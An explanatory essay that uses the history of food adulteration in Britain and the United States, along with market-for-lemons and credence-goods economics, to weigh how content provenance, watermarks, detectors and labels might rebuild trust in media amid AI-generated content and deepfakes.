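# Food Adulteration as a Precedent for AI Content Provenance: How Trust in Food Was Rebuilt and What Would Carry Over

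## What was pervasive food adulteration, and what is content provenance?

Food adulteration means secretly adding, removing or substituting something in a product so that it is not what the buyer asked for. In the nineteenth century it was common business practice in the cities of Britain, France and the United States. Dairymen watered milk, flour dealers whitened their flour with alum, and lard makers stretched lard with cottonseed oil. Over about a hundred years, journalists, chemists, manufacturers and governments developed defences against these practices, with uneven results.

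Content provenance is the record of where a photograph, video, recording or text came from and how it changed afterwards. It has become urgent because generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, now makes convincing media at almost no cost. Someone looking at a photograph in 2026 has to take it on trust, much as someone buying milk in 1850 did. It is less clear whether the remedies for milk would work for photographs.

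### Why adulteration spread

Widespread food adulteration is usually explained by the distance between producers and consumers. *Secret Ingredient* (2011), a Distillations magazine article on the history of chemistry, ties the problem to the Industrial Revolution, which cut townspeople off from the countryside that fed them. Middlemen in long, impersonal supply chains found ways to adulterate the food they handled. Alum made flour look more refined, and verdigris, a copper pigment, brightened faded pickles.

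People probably put up with adulteration more because they had little choice than because they were ignorant. Atkins (1991) gives lack of choice more weight in *Sophistication detected*, a history of the British milk trade, while accepting that town dwellers knew less about farm produce than their grandparents had. In the slums people bought milk from small general shops, a farthing's or a halfpenny's worth at a time, and many of them owed the shopkeeper money, which would have made it hard to accuse the shopkeeper of watering the milk.

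Distance made fraud easier, but milk was adulterated even when only two or three people handled it. Before the middle of the century, most of London's milk came from cows in or near the city. Retailers bought it from suburban cowkeepers, let it stand for about twelve hours, skimmed off the cream, watered the rest and sold it in the street. An 1807 survey of Middlesex farming put the profit on this at about 22 per cent, or fourpence a gallon. Some customers preferred to have the cow led to their door.

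Pressure for cheap food also encouraged adulteration. The Poor Law guardians, who ran the workhouses, usually accepted the lowest bid for supplies. In Bermondsey they bought milk at fivepence halfpenny a barn gallon when every other bidder had asked for at least a shilling, more than twice as much. No dairyman could supply whole milk at that price, and a doctor who investigated the contract found that all the milk was adulterated.

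Watered milk looks thin and bluish, so dealers coloured it, at first with a vegetable dye and later with synthetic dyes strong enough to work at one part in 200,000. About half the milk sold in towns seems to have contained colouring. Buyers were partly complicit. The managing director of one large London dairy tried for years to stop colouring its milk, but customers complained.

The same forces reached the United States later and on a larger scale. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes how a national market formed in the last decades of the century, as refrigerated rail cars let Chicago packers sell beef in New York and better canning let fruit and fish be shipped across the continent. Much of a family's food now came from another state, beyond the reach of local courts and inspectors. Ellen Richards, a leader of the home economics movement, complained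 in 1885 that buyers had "no idea of the processes by which articles are produced".

In a speech that Law and Libecap quote, a congressman explained in the same year why ordinary caution would not help. Someone who buys a shoe with a paper sole discovers the defect by wearing it, and can then hold the seller responsible in some way. Buyers of many adulterated foods never discover the adulteration, because detecting it takes a laboratory. Economists now use the term credence good for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.

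### How much of it there was

London milk is the best-documented case. Atkins gathered the available tests from before 1872 and concluded that the average sample contained about 25 per cent added water, and that dealers had skimmed off a third of the cream before adding the water. If the added water made up a quarter of the final liquid, customers got roughly half the butterfat of whole milk, because only three-quarters of the liquid was milk and that milk had kept two-thirds of its cream.

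Large institutions also bought adulterated milk. In 1872 the *British Medical Journal* examined the milk at eight major London hospitals and found that, on average, suppliers had taken out 63 per cent of the fat and added 23 per cent water. A year earlier the *Milk Journal* had found 47 per cent added water in the milk of one London workhouse authority and 29 per cent in another's. Both authorities bought from a dairy company with a good reputation.

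These numbers are rough and may be too high or too low. The chemist J. A. Wanklyn condemned 90 per cent of the London samples he tested in 1871 and 1872, but he required milk to contain 12 per cent solids. Britain's legal minimum, adopted in 1901, was 11.5 per cent, so some of the milk he failed would have been lawful thirty years later. Milk varies with the cow's breed, its feed and the time of day, and analysts argued for decades about how thin genuine milk could be.

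Other errors made fraud look less common than it was. Shopkeepers cheated regular customers more than strangers, so inspectors tended to get better milk. Officials used the lactometer, a float that measures density, to decide which samples to analyze fully, but dealers could doctor milk to pass it. The early tests were also far from a random sample of the city's supply. Even allowing a wide margin for all these problems, watering seems to have been normal practice among London milk dealers before 1872.

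For the United States, Law and Libecap rely on a 1902 Senate report that compiled about two decades of studies. They call adulteration "reasonably common", which is vaguer than the London figures. Investigators found watered or skimmed milk, butter mixed with margarine, lard containing cottonseed oil sold as pure leaf lard, and canned goods full of glucose and preservatives that the labels omitted.

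### Cheating, poison and margarine

People at the time used "adulteration" for practices that did different kinds of harm. Most of it cheated buyers, who got less food for their money when sellers put water in milk or cottonseed oil in lard. This could also harm health, since a workhouse child given half-strength milk got less nourishment, and the water may have been dirty.

Poisoning was the more frightening charge, and the evidence for it is mixed. Copper in pickles was a real hazard, and so were some of the preservatives that dairymen added to milk to hide its age. A British government committee at the turn of the century came across a pint containing eighty grains of boric acid, when the normal dose was four or five. But tests rarely found the more exotic additions to milk, such as calves' brains to make it froth. Law and Libecap find little support for the claim that dressed beef or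 canned food killed many people in America. Doctors who testified to Congress disagreed about whether borax was harmful.

The French chemist Mège-Mouriès invented margarine in 1869. It reached American shops in the early 1870s, and working-class families liked it because it cost much less than butter. Selling it as margarine cheated nobody, but a grocer who sold it as butter was guilty of misbranding, which means selling a product under a false or misleading label, whatever the product contains.

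Dairy farmers did not want to keep that distinction clear. They called margarine "the greasy counterfeit" and lobbied against the product itself, and in 1886 Congress responded by taxing it at two cents a pound and charging annual fees of $600 for manufacturers and $48 for shops. Makers of baking powder and whiskey also claimed that their rivals' products were impure or dangerous. A nineteenth-century accusation of adulteration is therefore not always evidence of fraud, since some came from competitors who were losing on price.

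### The main dates

In Britain, the chemist Friedrich Accum published a treatise on adulterated food in 1820. From 1851 to 1854, the doctor Arthur Hill Hassall tested foods for *The Lancet*, a medical journal, which printed the sellers' names. Parliament passed its first Act against adulteration in 1860, but it was weak. It allowed but did not require local authorities to appoint public analysts, chemists who test samples of food and drugs, and only seven took office in the United Kingdom over the next twelve years. An Act of 1872 emphasized sampling more, but prosecutors still had to prove intent. The Act of 1875 began the move to strict liability, under which a seller is guilty without proof of intent or knowledge. After a further Act in 1899, many retailers defended themselves with a warranty, a supplier's written guarantee that the goods were genuine. In France, Paris founded a municipal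 testing laboratory in 1878, and a national law against fraud in the sale of goods followed in 1905. The United States Congress passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act in 1906 and replaced it in 1938 with the broader Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

### Provenance, watermarks, detectors and labels

Suppose a local newspaper posts a photograph of a flooded high street. The photograph's provenance is its history, including which camera took it and when, who cropped it, and who published it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard, also called C2PA, for attaching this history to a media file with a digital signature that makes later tampering detectable. Content Credentials are the C2PA records that a viewer can open and inspect.

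A watermark is a signal in the picture itself, usually invisible, that software can read to identify the source. If an image generator had made the flood picture, the picture could carry a watermark in its pixels, which might remain after somebody removed the attached record. A detector is software that estimates from the content alone whether AI made it. If it flags the newspaper's genuine photograph, that is a false positive. An AI label is a visible notice, perhaps a line under the picture, that AI made or altered the content.

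None of these tools can establish whether the high street flooded on Tuesday. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of the technology, states that valid provenance does not prove content true, and that the viewer must still decide how much to trust whoever signed it. A real photograph of last year's flood, with a flawless provenance record, can run under a caption saying it was taken this week. The reverse problem is the liar's dividend, the advantage a dishonest person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. For example, the official who neglected the drains can claim that the newspaper's photograph was made with AI.

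### How much content is AI-generated in 2026

AI-generated content is hard to count, as watered milk was, because someone has to test samples and the tests are sometimes wrong. The most careful estimate for text comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In August 2026 about 24 per cent of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 32.8 per cent for pages only in English and 17 per cent for pages with no English. It was much higher on .com sites (29.5 per cent) than on American government sites (5.8 per cent), and higher on obscure sites than on well-connected ones. Since January 2025 the overall share has grown by about eight percentage points a year, nearly double the earlier pace.

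The team's handling of error sets the study apart. Hardly any web text from before 2022 came from AI, so a detector that flags a page from that period is almost certainly wrong, and the team used these old pages to measure how often that happened. They had set their main detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of human text in test collections, but it flagged 4.5 per cent of old English-only webpages and 28.5 per cent of old bilingual ones. In tests, it also missed about a quarter of fully AI-written English text and nearly two-thirds of the AI text in other languages. The 24 per cent figure is an estimate corrected for both kinds of error.

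*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same detector on the same archive and flagged 10 per cent of English-language pages in July 2026. Most of the gap is probably due to method. The study reports the share of pages flagged, without correcting for those the detector missed, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of .com pages from 2021, which suggests a stricter setting. Ten per cent is therefore close to a minimum, and a third is the better guess for English. Among pages dated after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the study found signs of AI in over a third. But only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and the Pew Research Center, which published the study, cautions that these are not a random subset of the web.

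For images and video the evidence is patchier. Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools, opened a new TikTok account in 2026 and classed 59 per cent of the first 500 videos as AI slop, according to Search Engine Journal's *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds*. The same test on YouTube's short videos gave 21 per cent. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes slop as synthetic content produced quickly and in bulk to catch attention, and treats it as only a subset of what AI generates. If Kapwing's staff judged the videos correctly, its figures would therefore understate the AI-generated share of those feeds. The figures also come from one new account on each platform, and established users may see something quite different.

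Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, looked for a narrower and more worrying category, deepfakes, which they defined as generated or manipulated media that resemble real people, places or events and would pass as authentic. They searched Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three of the researchers judged a sample of the results by eye. Of 400 posts, 43 (11 per cent) were deepfakes. This rate applies to sensitive search terms, not to whole platforms. It is probably too low even for those terms, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of fakery, which the best fakes don't show.

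The most striking figures come from music, because the streaming service Deezer runs a detector on everything it receives. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), a company announcement from October, reports nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of listening, and Deezer judged up to 85 per cent of that listening in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts to collect royalties. Deezer licenses its detector to other firms, so it has some commercial interest in making the problem look large. Still, most listeners may hear little of the AI-generated music that is uploaded, whereas Londoners drank the milk that dairymen had watered down.

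*Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported in November that 74 per cent of streaming users across eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. When Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined it in October, nearly 57 per cent held at least one such track. These were different groups of people, so the figures do not directly measure how many users were wrong. But in an earlier blind test for Deezer, 97 per cent of listeners failed to tell two AI songs from a human one, which makes recorded music close to a credence good with respect to its origin.

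### AI-generated does not mean false

All these figures measure origin, and an AI-generated item, like margarine, may be perfectly good when labelled as what it is. Weedon and colleagues describe AI-generated content ranging from art and office documents, through mass-produced filler, to election lies and scams. Their examples include a 2024 Venezuelan news programme with AI-generated presenters. Human journalists did the reporting, and the artificial faces helped to shield them from the government.

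Much misinformation contains no AI-generated material. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* covers posts from October 2025 in France, Spain, Poland and Slovakia that professional fact-checkers had judged individually. AI-generated images or video appeared in 24 per cent of the false or misleading posts on TikTok, 19 per cent on YouTube, 7 per cent on Facebook and 2.6 per cent on Instagram. A perfect AI detector on TikTok that month would have correctly identified about three-quarters of the misinformation as free of AI. These shares are a year old and have probably risen.

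## Why do fakes drive out honest goods when buyers cannot tell?

When buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, they pay the same price for both, and sellers of the good ones may leave the market. The economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain this in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.

### The market for lemons

Someone who has driven a car for a year knows roughly how good it is, but a buyer looking it over can't tell, and so offers a price that suits an average used car. Owners of good cars keep them because that price is too low, while owners of bad cars are happy to sell because it is more than their cars are worth. The average quality of the cars on sale therefore falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too.

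Akerlof's numerical example shows that this can stop trade completely. Cars range evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and buyers value every car at one and a half times as much, so every car ought to change hands. But if the price is 1, only owners of cars worth less than 1 to them will sell, and the average quality of the cars on offer is 0.5. Buyers, who can't tell the cars apart, value such a car at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. At a price of 0.6, the average quality drops to 0.3, which buyers value at 0.45. The same thing happens at every other price, so no cars sell. If buyers could see each car's quality and had enough money, they would buy every car, and the average sale would create a gain of 0.5.

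The total collapse depends on the numbers in the example. If buyers had valued the cars at more than twice what the owners did, all the cars could have sold at a single price. But Akerlof's argument about dishonesty holds even without a total collapse. He argues that people who pass off bad goods as good harm the buyers they cheat and also drive out honest trade that would have benefited both sides.

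### When buyers never find out

The buyer of a credence good may never discover a fault that the owner of a lemon would find sooner or later. The term comes from Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, who were writing about repairs and medical care, not food. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) argue that the problem arises when customers lack the expertise to judge what work is necessary and it is cheaper for one firm to both diagnose the fault and fix it. A motorist can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Chiu and Karni cite a finding that people in the Swiss canton of Ticino had a third more operations than doctors and doctors' relatives.

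Milk fits this account only loosely, because nobody needs an expert to tell them they need milk. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish selling people work they do not need from charging them for work they did not get. Watered milk is closer to the second, overcharging, since the customer pays for cream that is not there. If adulteration is treated as overcharging, the account fits food well, and Law and Libecap apply it to the American food trade.

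Some adulterated foods were not credence goods, because buyers could detect the fraud themselves. Akerlof describes Indian housewives sorting through rice from the bazaar to remove stones that someone had deliberately added, chosen to match the grains in colour and shape. The work was tedious, but they could do it at home. Buyers could also recognise watered milk until dealers learned to colour it, which helped turn milk into a credence good.

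This matters because a customer who never discovers the fraud cannot punish it by going elsewhere. Being a regular seems to have given London's milk buyers little protection, since shopkeepers cheated regulars more than strangers. Reputation can still work if someone else checks the goods, but the buyer's own experience is not enough.

### A worked example in milk

The dealer's gain in the 1807 Middlesex survey, fourpence a gallon or about 22 per cent, shows how large the temptation was. If the percentage refers to the cost of supplying whole milk, that cost was about 18 pence a gallon. So suppose that whole milk costs a dealer 18 pence a gallon and watered milk costs 14, and that buyers would pay 20 pence for milk they knew to be whole and 15 pence for milk they knew to be watered. Buyers cannot tell the two apart, but they know roughly how much of the town's milk is watered, so they pay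 what an average gallon is worth to them.

| Share of milk that is watered | Price per gallon | Honest dealer's profit | Cheating dealer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20d | 2d | 6d |
| 20% | 19d | 1d | 5d |
| 40% | 18d | nothing | 4d |
| 60% | 17d | 1d loss | 3d |
| All | 15d | 3d loss | 1d |

In every row, a dealer makes fourpence a gallon more by watering milk than by selling it whole. Until more than 40 per cent of dealers cheat, an honest dealer can still avoid a loss. Beyond that point, honest dealers lose money on every gallon and have to water their milk or leave the trade. In the last row, every dealer cheats and makes a penny a gallon, half of what each would have made if all had stayed honest. But any one dealer who went back to whole milk would lose threepence a gallon.

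The threshold is the honest dealer's profit in a clean market (2d) divided by the difference in value between whole and watered milk (5d). If buyers valued whole milk at 23 pence, the threshold would rise, and honest dealers could hold out until 62.5 per cent of the milk was watered. Price competition lowers the threshold. A cheat in a clean market could charge 17 pence, a penny less than whole milk costs the dealer, and still make threepence. The workhouse guardians encouraged this undercutting by habitually taking the lowest tender. Atkins reports that when Wanklyn examined the milk at fifty-seven London workhouses, only two were getting even "best skimmed milk".

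London's milk market before 1872 looks more like the bottom of this table than like Akerlof's car market, where no cars sell. People kept buying milk, though most of it was poor. One would expect this of a product that families needed and that was still worth something after watering.

Skimmed milk harmed the trade when dealers sold it under the same name and at the same price as whole milk, but not when they sold it openly. Lord Vernon's depots sold it in the London slums for a fraction of the price of whole milk, and in Glasgow it dominated the market. Atkins calls it a boon to the poor.

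### What a cure has to do

The example suggests two kinds of remedy. One is to make quality visible. If buyers could tell whole milk from watered, they would pay 20 pence for whole milk and 15 for watered. An honest dealer would then make twopence a gallon, more than the penny made by a dealer in watered milk.

The other is to make cheating cost more than it earns. A dealer who waters 20 gallons a day gains 80 pence a day. If inspectors catch him once in every hundred days on average, the fine has to exceed 8,000 pence, or about £33, to make watering unprofitable. If they catch him half as often, the fine has to be twice as large.

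Dulleck and Kerschbamer reach a similar pair of conditions for credence goods in general. In their model, sellers have reason to be honest if customers can verify what they received, or if the law makes sellers liable for inadequate work. The result also requires that customers be alike and that taking a diagnosis to another firm be expensive. Chiu and Karni drop the assumption that customers are alike and find that some fraud survives in every equilibrium, even though customers pay only if the repair works. This payment rule makes sellers liable for failures customers can see, but customers still cannot tell whether a successful repair was needed.

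The remedies Akerlof listed are guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences. He warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power, "with ill consequences of their own".

### Can people tell what AI made?

The model applies to media only if audiences are bad at telling genuine items from fakes, as they now are with video. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed each of 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5 per cent correctly, when guessing would have scored 50. In a smaller test by Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026), *Synthetic Realities*, 87 people judged 36 clips and got 60 per cent right. They scored 79 per cent on clips that AI had animated from a still picture, but 43 per cent, worse than guessing, on clips generated from a written prompt.

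News footage gives much the same result. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), three reviewers judged each of 17,850 videos. They were right in 60.3 per cent of judgments on generated videos and 71.9 per cent on real ones. They could also answer "uncertain", which counted as a miss, so their scores understate how well they would have done if forced to choose.

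Voices are a little easier to judge. For *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) ran an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgments on real English speech and fakes from 138 voice systems. Players spotted 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but accepted only 64.1 per cent of the real recordings, down from 72.7 per cent. Müller and Choong plausibly read this as growing distrust of real speech, though the later game used newer collections of recordings, so some of the drop may come from harder clips. The players had also chosen a game about spotting fakes, which probably made them more suspicious than people answering the phone.

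Accuracy varies widely in other voice studies. Many results reviewed in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) fall between 60 and 80 per cent, but students in one experiment recognized a clone of their professor's voice only 37 per cent of the time. In a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues, described in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time.

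How well people can identify AI-generated still images depends heavily on which images the researchers choose. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, picked 120 difficult cases, and 165 users scored 54 per cent. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a mean of 85 per cent among 1,664 people, who judged faces made by two well-known generators after four practice rounds. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) reports 76 per cent accuracy for AI images and 74 per cent for photographs, but accuracy on individual AI images ranged from 32 to 99 per cent. A forger can make many images and publish only the best, so the harder tests are probably a better guide to deliberate deception.

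The evidence on text is older. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) summarizes a large cross-country study from 2024 by Frank and colleagues, in which people often scored at or below chance when trying to identify AI-generated text, images and audio. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) cites an early test by Gao and colleagues, in which reviewers mistook 32 per cent of ChatGPT's scientific abstracts for genuine ones. Language models have improved a great deal since both studies.

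An accuracy of 62.5 per cent helps viewers only a little, and it can lead them to reject more genuine videos than fakes. In a feed of 1,000 videos, 200 of them AI-generated, a viewer who judges each kind with that accuracy would accept 575 as real. Of those, 87 per cent would be real, compared with 80 per cent of the whole feed. The viewer would reject the other 425 as AI-generated, but 300 of them, or 71 per cent, would be real.

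### The liar's dividend

The phrase "liar's dividend" comes from the law scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who used it in 2019. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the dividend as the probability a voter assigns to a genuine recording being fake. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine recordings. A voter who thinks that one scandalous recording in five is fake should give an unflagged one a 5 per cent chance of being fake. If the voter thinks half of them are fake, the chance rises to 17 per cent, which makes a politician's denial of the same recording more than three times as plausible. Public warnings about fakes may therefore make false denials more believable.

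The best evidence that such denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), which reports five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians, two from each party. In most of the experiments, the politician then stayed silent or falsely called the story fake. In some denials the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and in others the politician blamed political opponents.

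Both kinds of denial worked against written reports. In the two experiments that compared text with video, they raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations, a modest but meaningful effect. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of readers opposed the politician if he or she stayed silent, compared with 32 to 34 per cent after a denial. Claiming that the story was fake also worked better than apologizing. But this claim did not consistently make people disbelieve the scandal, so some may have welcomed an excuse to stay loyal. It also did not generally lower their trust in the media.

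The denials mostly failed against video. The exception was blaming opponents, which had no significant effect in February 2021 but raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in November 2022. Over that period, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent. Greater awareness may explain the change, but the second experiment also came just after an election, when partisan feeling was strong.

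These experiments predate today's video generators, and genuine video may since have become easier to discredit. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) conclude from a newer experiment that politicians may succeed in dismissing genuine audiovisual evidence as fake.

Fake scandals show the opposite pattern. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested 2,085 people and found that fake videos of a scandal damaged an innocent politician, while text-only fakes did not. Both results make sense if people trust video more than text, because that trust makes fake videos more convincing and real ones harder to deny. If viewers come to doubt video as they doubt text, fake videos should do less damage and false denials should become more effective.

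Results from outside the laboratory are less clear-cut. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol dismissed a damaging recording as an AI fake made by opponents. According to *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), the public was less trusting of Ardol's post, and more uncertain about it, than of a post containing an actual deepfake. Doubt about authenticity was only one of many reasons people gave for their distrust.

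A denial can be useful in court even if it convinces nobody. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) makes this point about the International Criminal Court, where a commander might say that someone had cloned the voice on a recorded order. The prosecution would then presumably need time and expert testimony to prove the recording genuine.

### What plays the part of price?

A newspaper with paying subscribers fits the milk example fairly well, because readers who doubt what they are getting can cancel. Most online content is free, so the example applies there only if something else plays the role of price.

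Someone who expects many fakes will believe each video a little less, much as the milk buyer offered a little less for each gallon. This hurts people who need to be believed, such as a witness with genuine footage of a crime, but it does not directly hurt a publisher who earns money from advertising, because viewers who doubt a video still see the same advertisements.

For that publisher, attention matters more. Suppose the readers of a town's news view 100,000 pages a month, worth £1,000 in advertising. Ten reports that cost £60 each to produce will earn £100 each. Now someone adds ten AI-generated articles that cost £1 each, and readers, unable to tell the difference, divide their attention evenly. Every article now earns £50, so the honest reports lose £10 each and the generated ones make £49. The honest reports start losing money when the seventh generated article is added.

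Honest milk dealers suffered because buyers became suspicious and paid less. Generated articles hurt honest reporters even if no reader ever becomes suspicious, because they take up time that readers would have spent on the reporters' work. The temptation is also much larger than in the milk trade. Watering milk gained a dealer about 22 per cent, while generating an article instead of reporting one saves nearly the whole cost.

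Readers also pass content on, which gives it more attention at no cost to the publisher. Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to share each clip with family or friends. The average was low, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale, but participants who were overconfident in their judgments were more willing to share. This is only a correlation with stated intentions, but it suggests that overconfident readers may not discount doubtful content at all, and some readers want the falsehood anyway.

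The example's weakest assumption is that attention divides evenly. AI-generated music gets few plays on Deezer despite its large share of uploads, so honest musicians lose far less than that share would imply. Listeners go to artists they know, and recommendation systems direct much of their other listening. Where income follows attention, a label would help honest publishers only if it led readers to view the fakes less often or recommendation systems to show them less often.

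## What did exposing the fraud in public achieve?

Exposing adulteration made laws against it possible but seldom stopped the fraud. Britain's first famous exposure came in 1820 and its first reasonably effective statute in 1875. Identifying particular sellers or products did more good than telling people that food in general was bad.

### Accum's treatise

Friedrich Accum was a German chemist who gave popular lectures in London. His *Treatise on Adulterations of Food and Culinary Poisons* sold a thousand copies within a month in 1820. It warned of copper in green sweets, lead in Spanish olive oil and sulphuric acid in vinegar, and it gave readers simple tests to try at home. Accum also named cheating traders, but only those he found in parliamentary papers and other public records. Readers learned who had been caught in the past, but not much about their local shops.

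Accum's campaign ended badly. In December 1820 a librarian at the Royal Institution cut a hole in the wall and saw Accum through it, tearing pages out of a journal. A magistrate dismissed the case because he considered loose pages to be waste paper, but the Institution then prosecuted Accum for stealing paper worth 14 pence, and he went back to Germany. The Library of Congress (2024) attributes his departure to the anger his book aroused. He had received threats, but there is no clear evidence that food traders were behind the prosecution.

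Forty years passed before Parliament acted. *Cuando alimentarse era peligroso para la salud* (Canales and Carbajal, 2012), a study of the mid-century British campaign, describes a public that seemed resigned to doubtful food, though each new scandal briefly alarmed people.

### The Lancet prints names

The next campaign began in 1850, when the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Charles Wood, told Parliament that nobody could detect chicory in ground coffee. Arthur Hill Hassall showed that it was easy with a microscope. Thomas Wakley, a radical MP who edited *The Lancet*, then hired him to test London's food. Two trusted assistants bought the samples anonymously, and from 1851 to 1854 the journal published the results with the names and addresses of both honest and dishonest traders.

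Hassall's team found that 61 per cent of 2,077 samples of food, drink, drugs and tobacco were adulterated. All 49 loaves contained alum, and 168 of 203 coffees failed. The samples were not representative, because the team tested far more coffee than bread and bought all their milk in a prosperous part of the West End, where it was probably better than average. The few lawsuits against the journal all failed, but critics said the cost of going to court deterred injured traders, so this record is only weak evidence that every result was right.

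*The Times* and other papers spread the findings well beyond the medical profession. Fisher, in *Tea and Food Adulteration, 1834-75*, calls printing the names a daring step. Printing them also made this campaign different from earlier ones.

The milk example from the previous section shows why. Suppose buyers believe that a fifth of the town's milk is watered, and so pay 19 pence a gallon. A newspaper correctly reports that the share is three-fifths, but does not name the dealers responsible. The price falls to 17 pence. Honest dealers, who were making a penny a gallon, now lose a penny, while the cheats still make threepence. If the newspaper had instead printed a reliable list of which dealers watered their milk, buyers would have paid 20 pence for honest milk and 15 for watered.

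Dishonest traders could also exploit a general alarm. James Robinson, a grocer in Bishopsgate Street, put up a huge sign warning the public about the "iniquitous" adulteration of coffee by other shopkeepers. Hassall tested Robinson's coffee and found a large amount of chicory in it.

Some named traders suffered. A baker called Clapperton complained about his treatment and gave up the business five years later. Firms that passed the tests, such as the coffee sellers Knight and Sons, put the result in their advertisements. But most traders had little reason to fear being named. London had about 7,000 places licensed to sell beer, for example, and Hassall's team tested only 52 samples of porter and stout.

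### Did the shops improve?

*The Lancet* tested London's food again in 1861 and 1862, found 102 of 205 samples adulterated, and took credit for the improvement. The second survey covered fewer products, but in the first survey about 64 per cent of samples from the same broad groups of food had been adulterated, so there may have been a real, modest fall. Even so, a buyer still had about an even chance of being cheated ten years after the most thorough exposure of the century.

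Exposure seems to have worked better when buyers could recognize the bad product. Hassall found that 96 per cent of green tea was adulterated, against 37 per cent of black. Buyers could easily tell the two apart, and Canales and Carbajal think the findings contributed to a fall in sales of green tea. Buyers couldn't avoid alum in the same way, because it was in every loaf.

Poisonous colourings may have declined too. In 1854, 87 of 101 coloured sweets contained them; in late 1858, 24 of 44 did. Other forms of cheating continued. Only six of another 50 sweets tested in 1858 were unadulterated, and most of the others contained flour or starch.

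### The Bradford poisoning

The 1858 tests followed a mass poisoning. That October, a Bradford confectioner sent to a druggist for "daff", a cheap white powder, often plaster, that sweet makers substituted for some of the sugar. The druggist was ill, and his inexperienced assistant supplied twelve pounds of arsenic by mistake. The arsenic went into peppermint lozenges, which a market trader began selling a few days later. About 20 people died and some 200 fell ill.

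The confectioner explained that he had to use daff in lozenges sold for less than tenpence a pound, and that this was normal in the trade. The market trader had paid sevenpence halfpenny. The authorities charged the confectioner, the druggist and the assistant with manslaughter, but all three went free. The court treated the deaths as an accident and did not consider the trade in adulterants that had made them possible.

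The Bradford poisoning revived a stalled political campaign. John Postgate, a Birmingham surgeon who had once worked for a grocer, had been pressing for public analysts since 1854. His ally in Parliament, William Scholefield, had obtained an inquiry that heard 57 witnesses. Scholefield introduced a bill in 1857 but withdrew it when it looked certain to lose, with the public galleries full of traders. He tried again after the poisoning, and the first Act passed in 1860.

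The law was weak, for reasons that also help explain the long delay after 1820. Grocers, bakers and druggists were well organized, ratepayers did not want to pay for analysts, and many politicians thought buyers should look after themselves. In March 1860 seven London bakers visited a minister, George Cornewall Lewis, to object to the bill. The next day he put their case to the House of Commons.

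Exposure gave reformers evidence and an audience, but it did not remove any of these obstacles. Reformers still needed years of lobbying and support from within the trade. Fisher notes that the 1875 Act won over manufacturers partly because it distinguished adulterated food from openly mixed products, such as Colman's mustard with its declared turmeric.

### Wiley, Adams and Sinclair

The American campaign stalled in a similar way. Members of Congress proposed more than a hundred food bills between 1880 and 1906, according to the Library of Congress, but rival producers blocked many of them. Cottonseed oil interests stopped a bill in 1892 that lard producers had supported, and by 1900 any wording of a bill offended one of the two camps of baking powder makers.

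Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, kept public attention on food adulteration. He fed preservatives to a dozen young male employees, who followed strict diets and underwent frequent examinations and tests of their urine and faeces. American Heritage's *Doctor Wiley and His Poison Squad* describes him as a tireless and witty speaker who recited comic verse about adulterated pepper at banquets. The experiment received wide publicity, but Congress still did not pass a law.

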